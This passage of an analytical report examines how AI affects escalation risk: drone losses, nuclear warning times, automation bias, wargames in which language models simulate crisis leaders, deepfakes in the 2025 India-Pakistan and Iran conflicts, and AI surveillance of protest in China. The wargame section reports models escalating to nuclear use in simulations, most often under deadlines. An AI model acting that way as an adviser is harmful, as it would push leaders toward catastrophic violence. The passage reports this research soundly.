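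A real case fits the pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due because a general had told him about 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, and a week after the rocket attack it killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. The comparison is loose because much else had changed in those six months, but the death of one American seems to have mattered more than the loss of an expensive drone.

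Lin-Greenberg's study weakens the claim that unmanned forces make war more likely, but doesn't refute it, because it covers only what happens after a drone is lost. Governments may also send drones on missions for which they would never risk a pilot. If losing a drone is one-fifth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed plane, drones reduce the danger only if they lead to fewer than five times as many losses. Nobody has measured how many more aircraft are lost when governments use drones.

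The finding also covers only drones that people fly by remote control, and only the side that loses the drone. After an American drone killed Soleimani, Iran replied with ballistic missiles. A government whose own people have died has little reason to care whether the attacking aircraft had a pilot on board. If the attacker blames a software fault, that government has to decide whether to believe it.

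### Less time to decide

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and reach a leader, who has to decide what to do.

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next person in Petrov's position may trust the machine without questioning it.

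Haste can be deadly even without AI. In January 2020, hours after firing its missiles, Iran was expecting an American counterattack. An air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had about ten seconds to decide.

In principle, AI could give leaders more time to decide. If they have 20 minutes to respond to a warning and their staff need 12 to check it, eight are left for the decision. Software that checks it in two minutes would leave 18. But the gain disappears if a rival builds faster missiles, or if commanders come to expect an answer as soon as the software has one. *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Federation of American Scientists wrote after workshops with more than 300 people, warns that AI may compress response times and make failures harder to correct.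 It recommends independent review and detailed logs for AI in systems connected to nuclear weapons.

Some states have more reason than others to accept the risk of automating their nuclear forces. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that these forces must always be ready to launch on command but must never launch by accident, and that it is effectively impossible to guarantee both. A government that trusts its existing systems can keep people in charge, but one that fears an attack will destroy its headquarters may prefer to automate its warning systems, its choice of targets or even the launch.

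Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union considered a system that would launch its surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership, according to the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). The Soviet Union seems to have settled on a version that would pass launch authority to officers in the field. Geist and Lohn point out that large automatic retaliation is good at deterring a surprise attack but terrible in a crisis, when both sides are moving their forces and false alarms are more likely.

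Schwartz and Horowitz see another motive for automating nuclear forces. A state that wants to seize territory could use automation to make its threats more believable, since a rival cannot hope that the leader will lose his nerve if the leader no longer makes the decision. Their experiments suggest that such threats may be more credible.

### How far people rely on AI advice

Most nuclear powers have promised that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still advise those humans, so it matters how readily people follow its advice.

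In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, published 2024) tested how much people rely on AI by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, on which they could get help from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. A short course on a new warning system could therefore make an officer's judgement worse before longer training improved it. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and officers may behave differently.

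Puscas warns that relying too little on a system can lead to escalation, as relying too much can. For example, an officer who has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

Experts don't necessarily take a weapon's accuracy into account when they advise on its use. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 people from universities, government, the armed forces and intelligence agencies, divided into 48 teams. In the game, Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and each team advises the US president on when to use a new AI weapon. Some teams read that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was less so, but this made no significant difference to their advice. In the second round, the president has used the weapon regardless of what the teams advised, and it has malfunctioned and killed members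 of the Chinese militia.

### Language models in charge of a crisis

Lamparth and colleagues used the same wargame to compare people with language models, giving three OpenAI models the players' briefing and asking them to simulate teams. The oldest, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the human teams on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts.

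The models were more likely than people to recommend holding fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon pick targets. Their simulated discussions were a poor substitute for real ones because the imaginary players hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This lack of disagreement would be a serious fault in an adviser, because leaders in a crisis need to hear the case for waiting as well as the case for acting.

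In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in sole charge of eight imaginary countries. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight for 14 days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, often suddenly. Most escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models dated from 2023, and one, GPT-4-Base, lacked the extra training that makes commercial models follow human preferences.

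Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature. They reran part of the game with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and made two changes that any user could make. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down ways of calming the situation before it acted cut the score by 57% and reduced nuclear attacks from roughly six in ten games to zero.

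This is good evidence that careless use accounts for part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that the problem is solved, because Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a country could get a perfect score by surrendering. The remedy also depends on users wanting restraint, and an impatient commander could just as easily tell the model to plan for victory.

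The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would do. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. They never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side back down only a quarter of the time.

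The rules of the game partly explain this. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had acted more forcefully, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player that made concessions was likely to lose. Players also did not have to live with the destruction afterwards, as real leaders would, and that prospect is a large part of why leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

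But the rules don't explain why the same model behaved so differently from one game to another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, just before time ran out, chose a nuclear campaign it described as "controlled".

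Payne had also added accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent. An accident turned that campaign into all-out nuclear war. A similar error could start the exchange between A's and B's boats, but here the other side had no way to learn that it was an error. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once.

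Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a single decision in each of 76 crises, most of which had several versions with different countries. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

That result is closer to Payne's 95% than it looks, because small tendencies add up over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it. The rules of Payne's game could account for much of the remaining gap.

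Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the possible answers in a different order. All five answers agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases, so two officers who put the same question to the same model could get different advice. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect what people have written about North Korea or what a weak state in its position would sensibly do, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

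Games like these can show whether a deadline, a country's name or a line of instructions changes a model's choices, and so what a government should test before it buys a model, but they cannot show how likely a war is. No government is known to let a language model decide on war, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions. The results matter if staff use models to draw up options and tired superiors accept the first one, but none of these experiments gave a model's advice to a real leader. Wargames with human players also differ from a real crisis, because the players know that nobody will die.

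### Hidden missiles and submarines

The fear of losing a second-strike capability is older than these models. In 2017 RAND held three workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear weapons, and Geist and Lohn used them to consider how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040. More accurate weapons have made missiles in silos easier to destroy, so the United States, Russia and China also put missiles on submarines and trucks, which an enemy has to find first. AI could help find them by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors and picking out the few signals that matter.

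Like Karl Mueller, Geist and Lohn think that rivals' beliefs matter at least as much as the technology. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. One reason could be that it tempts its owner to attack but leaves the victim with enough missiles to retaliate. A war could then start if the threatened state fired its missiles before losing them, retaliated after an attack that failed to destroy them all, or launched by accident while its forces were on alert. Non-nuclear missiles could increase the danger, since a threat to use them against launchers is much easier to believe than a threat to use nuclear ones.

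States have already reacted to such fears. Russia, worried about American targeting and missile defences, developed Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast by itself. It also reinvested in large silo-based missiles. Silos are easy to find, so Russia has an incentive to launch these missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them, which leaves its leaders very little time to check a warning. Geist and Lohn describe how one state's precaution can alarm several others. The United States may want to track a small nuclear power's mobile missiles, but Russia and China worry that the same technology could later find theirs.

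The specialists disagreed about whether AI could do this. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a leading expert on generating fake data, replied that states would always be able to fool the software, for example with decoys. This resembles Fearon's argument that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against general AI. But deception can also do harm, because an enemy that can fool a tracking system may be able to fool a warning system too. Others suggested attacking the sensors and communications links that the software depends on, though in a crisis that could easily look like the start of a nuclear attack.

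A recent attack on nuclear forces did not lead to nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia and used them to attack long-range bombers. Russia had been using these aircraft to fire missiles at Ukraine, but they are also part of its nuclear forces. American officials estimated that about ten aircraft were destroyed. Ukraine's security service said AI had guided some of the drones after they lost their signal. Russia responded with heavy conventional bombardment.

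This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the case that worries Geist and Lohn. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt and its leaders did not have to choose between using their weapons and losing them.

AI could also make nuclear forces safer. Geist and Lohn suggest that a reliable AI adviser could reduce human error and help rivals read each other's intentions, and that AI could help inspectors verify treaties. Many of the experts doubted that any adviser could be protected from an enemy trying to hack it or corrupt its data.

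Most of the experts expected AI to improve greatly by 2040 but to remain fallible and worse than people at some things. Geist and Lohn focus on that future because they think the extremes matter less for nuclear strategy. If AI stalled, little would change, and a superintelligence would transform the world so completely that nuclear weapons would be a secondary concern. They think the threat to second-strike forces comes mainly from AI that is powerful enough to frighten a rival but can still be wrong.

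## Synthetic media: has a fabricated image or voice changed a crisis?

Forged evidence, like a misleading sensor or adviser, can cause leaders to misjudge a rival. A fake video of country A's top general ordering an attack might persuade country B to attack first. When fighting breaks out between states, forgeries now circulate within hours, but it is much harder to find a government that changed course because of one.

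### What it takes to clone a person

Many deepfakes of politicians start with a genuine video. The forger picks a speech or press conference and writes new words for it. A voice-cloning program, which has learned from recordings of many people how voices differ, takes a sample of the politician's voice and reads the new words in it. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that needed only a three-second sample. Another program then redraws the mouth in each frame to match the new audio.

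Cloning a voice and redrawing the speaker's mouth to match costs far less than fabricating a whole video, according to Pamposh Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian team that examines suspect recordings for fact-checkers. She explains in The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* that free tools make copies good enough to fool an untrained ear, and that politicians are easy to copy because so many recordings of them exist. The redrawn mouth can leave traces, as in one fake of Pakistan's prime minister where his moustache vanished in some frames. Sound offers fewer clues, and forgers add breathing or music that confuses detection software.

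Newer programs can make a video from a written description. Fact-checkers often expose a fake by finding the original footage, but a video made this way has no original.

### How a fake could make a crisis worse

The simplest danger is that a leader believes the fake. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reacted to an invented news story in which an Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. The forger needed only a website. Asif replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

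Voice cloning also lets a forger approach officials privately. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers and others. American officials called the attempts unsophisticated and said they failed. Governments can usually check such a message by calling an embassy or consulting their own intelligence services. A fake is most dangerous when leaders have only minutes to respond and it confirms what they already fear.

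A fake can also do harm if leaders know it is false but their voters believe it. In the standard account of this problem, published in 1994, James Fearon argued that leaders who back down in public lose support at home, an effect he called audience costs. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador, so that the exchange sounded insulting, and released it to the press. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it within a week. Both governments already had reasons to fight, so historians cannot say that the telegram alone caused the war.

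Fakes can also make people doubt real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit this gives liars, but the same doubt can hurt someone who is telling the truth. In late 2018, after President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of public view for months following a stroke, his government released a New Year video in which he looked stiff, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, and their leader said the video had added to doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. The coup failed, and later forensic analysis found no evidence that the video had been manipulated.

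### Four days in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a good test of these dangers, because both countries have nuclear weapons and false reports spread widely in both. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. There was no footage of the shooting, so people shared AI images instead. India also blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including that of the established newspaper *Dawn*.

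Shortly after midnight on 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian jets in reply. Pakistani accounts on X soon posted fake videos of damaged buildings. The fact-checker Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of the day (*Truth is the casualty*, 2025). Aaj Tak, a major Hindi news channel, showed footage of missiles that it said were hitting the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) traces the footage to an October 2023 report on Israeli air strikes on Gaza.

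On 8 May, a video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, regretfully confirming the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of it, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published stories based on it. The News Minute reports that the clip reached prime-time television debates, though it dates the clip's spread to the previous night.

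Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* explains how its fact-checkers showed that the clip was fake. They noticed that Chaudhry's lips did not match his words, searched for individual frames and found a December 2024 press conference where the same journalists sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. A detection program rated the sound 99% likely to be AI-generated and the pictures only 3%. The Times of India rewrote its story, and the other two newspapers took theirs down.

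The correction was fairly quick, though a government at war can make many decisions in a day. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) cites a post from 8 May that already said the clip appeared to be altered. Chatterjee published a fact-check, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025), at 1:15 the next afternoon.

On 9 May, Times Now Navbharat, a Hindi news channel, falsely announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Other channels falsely reported that India had invaded Karachi or captured Islamabad, or that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest.

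**10 May.** After further missile and drone attacks, the two armies' directors of military operations spoke on their hotline and agreed to stop. American diplomats had been pressing both sides.

The forged admission probably could not have fooled the Indian government for long, because Indian commanders would have had radar and missile data if their forces had shot down two jets. The government also had a loss of its own to hide. The Wire's *Three things the CDS interviews in Singapore tell us* recounts that India did not confirm until 31 May that it had lost fighters on the first night. During the fighting, the Indian authorities had blocked The Wire's website for about a day, until it took down a report of Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made Indian jet. Indian viewers could therefore watch a forged Pakistani admission while their government suppressed a report about India's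 own losses.

### How much of it was AI?

Unlike Chaudhry's video, most of the false material was not a deepfake. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. They found that recycled footage was the most common kind of false material on both sides. Indian accounts reused pictures from Gaza and Ukraine, and Pakistani accounts reused footage of a tanker explosion in Dubai. Other posts passed off clips from video games such as *Arma 3* as air battles. The AI fakes included an image of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, making Pakistan's army chief sign the ceasefire, and videos falsely showing an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh, in Pakistani captivity.

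The think tank gives no totals for each kind, but some of its examples show how widely single posts spread on X:

| Kind of fake | Example | Views |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins after Indian strikes | 9.6 million |
| Video-game clip | Pakistani jets shot down over the Indian town of Bhuj | 2.2 million |
| Recycled footage | Bombing in Gaza, presented as Indian strikes | 727,000 |

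An AI image therefore had by far the largest audience of the three, although recycled footage was more common overall. View counts do not show how many people believed a post, or whether they would have believed an old photograph just as readily. An old photograph did fool an Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, who shared a picture of a 2023 naval exercise that several news outlets used to illustrate an attack on Karachi's port.

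Only 73 of the 437 posts on X that Khan, Raj and Khan examined carried a Community Note, a label that lets users correct a post. Some people turned to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which often gave wrong or outdated answers.

Much of the deception was also deliberate. One Indian account with more than 460,000 followers urged people to spread any news that hurt Pakistan, whether true or false. Software that detects fakes does little to stop people from sharing stories they know are false.

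### Could the clash have spiralled?

In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Wan (2026) argues that AI-enabled disinformation in this crisis "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", with a nuclear confrontation possible. He cites a magazine article on the online battle and a remark by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, about the resources his forces had spent countering false stories.

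Chauhan estimated that the armed forces spent about 15% of their time countering false stories, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* (2025). That is a serious burden during a war, but it does not show that a false story brought either country closer to escalation. The figure also covers every sort of rumour, not just those made with AI. The Wire's *Armed forces diverting resources to fight misinformation is a matter of concern* adds that many of those responsible were inside India.

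The available evidence on the two governments' decisions suggests more control than Wan implies. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that both sides tried to calibrate their attacks and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. She found that both sides believed they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. Her interviewees may flatter their own governments in hindsight, but the hotline worked and the fighting stopped after four days.

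False reports of victory could have made it easier to stop fighting. According to McClafferty, stories that let each side save face helped to end the crisis, and both governments declared that they had won. But people who believe their army has taken Islamabad may also question why it is withdrawing. After the ceasefire, Indian nationalists abused Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, who had announced it, so fiercely that he locked his X account. This anger made stopping harder for the government, but the ceasefire held.

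Some evidence does support Wan's concern. McClafferty found that each side's confidence that nuclear war was unlikely encouraged it to take greater risks with conventional weapons. The Stimson Center reports that both sides were sometimes surprised by the other's actions, and it expects future crises to become more severe. BASIC, the London think tank that published McClafferty's study, judges that the governments lost more control over information than in past crises.

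The timing of a fake also matters. On 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, Indian accounts spread a false story about a radiation leak in Pakistan, using old photographs of Covid patients and a forged government letter. Pakistan's leaders could check their own facilities for a leak. But had the story spread during the missile strikes, Indian leaders might have wondered whether Pakistan believed its nuclear forces were under attack and was about to use them. Wan's claim is plausible for a fake like this during the strikes, but "easily" is too strong for what happened in May.

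### Iran in 2025 and 2026

A month later, AI played a larger part in the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. In between, Google had released Veo 3, which turns a written description into realistic video with sound. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study by Khan, Khan and colleagues for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, describes fabricated footage of successful strikes from both sides. An account linked to the Iranian government reposted a fake clip of Iranian air defences shooting down an Israeli jet. Other clips showed Iranians celebrating Israeli attacks. The BBC's verification team reported that the three most-watched fakes it found had more than 100 million views in total.

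These videos mostly exaggerated a war that both governments had already chosen to fight. Israel could count its own aircraft, and Iran could inspect the sites that Israel had hit. The clips could still deceive foreign governments and citizens, who could not make those checks. The foundation is strongly critical of Israel. It describes what people posted but does not measure how the posts affected opinion, either in this war or in the fighting between India and Pakistan.

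AI fakes were again widespread after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Many fake videos of missile strikes favoured Iran. Some false stories involved countries outside the war. One was that Pakistan was hosting American troops, which Pakistani officials blamed on agents from neighbouring Afghanistan and India. The Digital Rights Foundation says the story's origin is still unclear.

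Forgers also produced fake satellite images, which may matter more than fake explosions because journalists use satellite images to check what governments say. In 2019 India said it had killed 300 militants in an air strike on a training camp at Balakot in Pakistan. Reuters obtained satellite pictures in which the buildings looked virtually unchanged. If people learn to distrust such pictures, a government could more easily dismiss them. The United States and other countries with their own satellites can photograph a site again, and commercial companies can check their archives, but smaller states and the public have to rely on what others tell them.

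Viewers also flagged genuine videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as fakes. Wartime leaders commonly appear on live video to show that they are alive and in charge. An enemy that wrongly concluded a leader was dead might attack to exploit the confusion, or stop looking for someone to negotiate with. Nobody has shown that Iran's leaders made this mistake, but in Gabon in 2019, doubts about a genuine video contributed to a coup attempt.

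### Do people spot fakes, and do fakes change their minds?

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, covering 56 papers and more than 86,000 participants, found that people judged correctly about 55.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the same person as the real one about 80% of the time and recognised AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time.

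People can fail to spot a fake without changing their minds because of it. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed 5,750 Americans invented scandals about a politician. Deepfake videos convinced nearly half of the viewers, but false headlines and false audio worked just as well. This fits what happened in India and Pakistan, where an old photograph with a new caption was often enough to mislead people. AI may mainly add the ability to make pictures of events for which no old photograph exists, such as a particular general admitting a specific loss.

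Warning people that a video is fake does not always stop it from influencing them. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. Newspapers that quietly deleted the story about Chaudhry's admission may therefore have left some readers believing it. The result also raises doubts about how well mandatory labels on AI content would work.

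The liar's dividend also has experimental support. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or said nothing. This worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss.

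These participants were all members of the public judging clips in a survey, with nothing at stake. The results suggest that forgers can inflame a population and that liars can benefit from doubt. They are much weaker evidence of whether a forger could fool a defence minister who can consult intelligence officers, although Asif's reply to the Israeli threat shows that ministers do not always do so.

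### Has a government acted on a fake?

No public evidence shows that a government has attacked, escalated or surrendered because of an AI-made image or voice. The most ambitious known attempt came in March 2022, when hackers used a Ukrainian news site to post a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukraine's government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier. Zelensky quickly posted a genuine reply, and his army kept fighting.

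To prove that a fake changed a crisis, researchers would need evidence, such as a briefing note or message log, that it reached the decision-makers before they decided. They would also need to show that the decision-makers believed it and then did something they had not already planned. The clearest case would be an order that a government gave after seeing a fake and withdrew when somebody exposed it. In May 2025 India decided to strike before the deepfake of Chaudhry appeared, and no known Indian order resulted from it.

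A government may cite a fabricated statement without believing it. In May 2017 hackers planted invented quotations from the emir of Qatar, including praise for Iran, on the website of Qatar's state news agency. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations less than two weeks later. American intelligence officials later told the *Washington Post* that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, the quotations were a pretext for at least one of those governments. AI would make such a pretext easier to produce, since it could now fake a recording of the emir saying the words.

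The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. Governments keep wartime records secret, often for decades, and few leaders would volunteer that a forger had fooled them. The fakes that outsiders can study are also the public ones, which thousands of people can check. Alt News could trace Chaudhry's clip because millions of people could see it. If someone sent a cloned voice to a single commander, as the impostor posing as Rubio did with foreign ministers, nobody else would hear it and notice that something was wrong.

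## Automated surveillance: does it steady governments or unsettle them?

Automated surveillance is supposed to help a government know what is happening, which forgeries make harder. Rulers who can see who is organising a protest may be able to stop it. Some researchers think this makes governments more secure, while others think it hides anger that will come out later. The war on Iran has added the worry that an enemy can take over the cameras.

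### How the tools pick people out

A face-matching program turns the face in a camera image into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The program compares the list with those from photographs on file, such as identity cards, and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold the police have set. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

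Police can learn little about someone's plans from a name, so they add other records. Together, the records can single out a person when none of them would by itself. Suppose 40 workers gather outside a town hall to demand unpaid wages, and cameras identify 25 of them. Phone networks log which masts each handset connects to, and these logs show that 12 of the 25 spent the previous evening in the same block of flats. One resident of that block has bought a train ticket to the provincial capital for next Friday, so police visit him on Thursday night.

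China has gone furthest in Xinjiang, its north-western region. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state there has combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores into one system for monitoring the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. It notes that many of the parts are older than recent AI, which mainly adds speed and scale. Police in democracies use similar tools. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) lists cameras, face recognition, location data and data mining among those used to track protesters. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow in its dispute with the Pentagon.

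### A thousand wrong alerts

Suppose police in a city of a million people are looking for 100 suspects. Their program finds 90% of them and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 suspects and about 1,000 innocent people, so about 8% of its alerts will be right. The share is this low because the people the program is looking for are rare, as with the lists that Lavender produced in Gaza.

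If the police set a stricter threshold that cut false matches to 0.01% but found only 60 of the 100 suspects, about 37% of alerts would be correct. Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", because a strict threshold misses suspects while a looser one provokes a backlash among the innocent people it catches. Lian argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem.

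Better engineering can reduce false alerts, though, and so can a second source of data. Suppose the police follow up an alert only if the person's phone was also near the last protest, and that this is true of 80% of the suspects flagged and 2% of the innocent people flagged. That leaves 72 suspects and 20 innocent people, so 78% of the remaining alerts are correct. Linking records is therefore more powerful than any one tool, but this check stops working once suspects learn to leave their phones at home.

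Somebody also has to act on the alerts. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes sociologist Han Zhang's argument that information alone does not stop a protest. Rulers have always depended on local police and, in China, on "grid workers", who each watch a small neighbourhood, and have had little way of knowing whether these people patrolled. If two officers need half a day for each visit, the 1,090 alerts in the first example would take 1,090 working days of officers' time.

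### Evidence that surveillance steadies rulers

*AI-tocracy* is the most detailed study of whether these tools prevent unrest. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from the news. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from face-recognition companies.

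When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the surrounding countryside) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a number varies, the authorities' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases barely rose beforehand, which suggests that officials were reacting to the unrest. Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

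It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most surveillance, so a simple comparison would make the cameras seem to cause the protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used conditions that no local official controls, combining local weather, such as thunder and rain, with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest rose when these conditions favoured it, but less in prefectures whose police already had more face recognition.

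One standard deviation more face recognition cut the effect of favourable conditions on protests by a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. If favourable conditions brought eight extra protests to a typical prefecture, they would bring six to one with more face recognition and four to one with more of both. Cameras without the software made no difference.

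Beraja and colleagues checked whether prefectures that buy AI are simply better run. Face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, so good administration is an unlikely explanation. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The method also relies heavily on protests elsewhere in China, because weather alone predicts unrest poorly. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

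*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, reached a similar conclusion with different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their positions with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful only where they can see them, while face recognition lets police identify organisers and reach them before a crowd forms. The link between face recognition and fewer protests is a correlation, so cities that buy the technology may be calmer for other reasons.

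The pattern extends beyond China. Wright (2020) compared dictatorships and found that digital repression, which includes much besides AI, lowers the risk of protest. Rulers who can stop people from gathering have less need to use force against them, so autocracies "may end up looking less violent," as Beraja told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024).

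### Does quiet mean content?

Protest in China has continued, and by some counts it has grown. A Sky News analysis cited by Tibetan Review found 48% more incidents in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. It used figures from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 protests between April and June 2026. The monitor finds most of its cases on social media and misses many, so part of the rise could come from better searching. Carrozza and colleagues conclude that the evidence for digital control is ambiguous. One of them, Kevin Slaten, leads the monitor's research, so their article is not an independent check on its figures.

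Even if the rise is real, it does not contradict *AI-tocracy*. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests a year. A slump then raises the number people would hold to 2,000, and new surveillance prevents a quarter of those. The country will have 1,500 protests, 50% more than before, even though the surveillance works.

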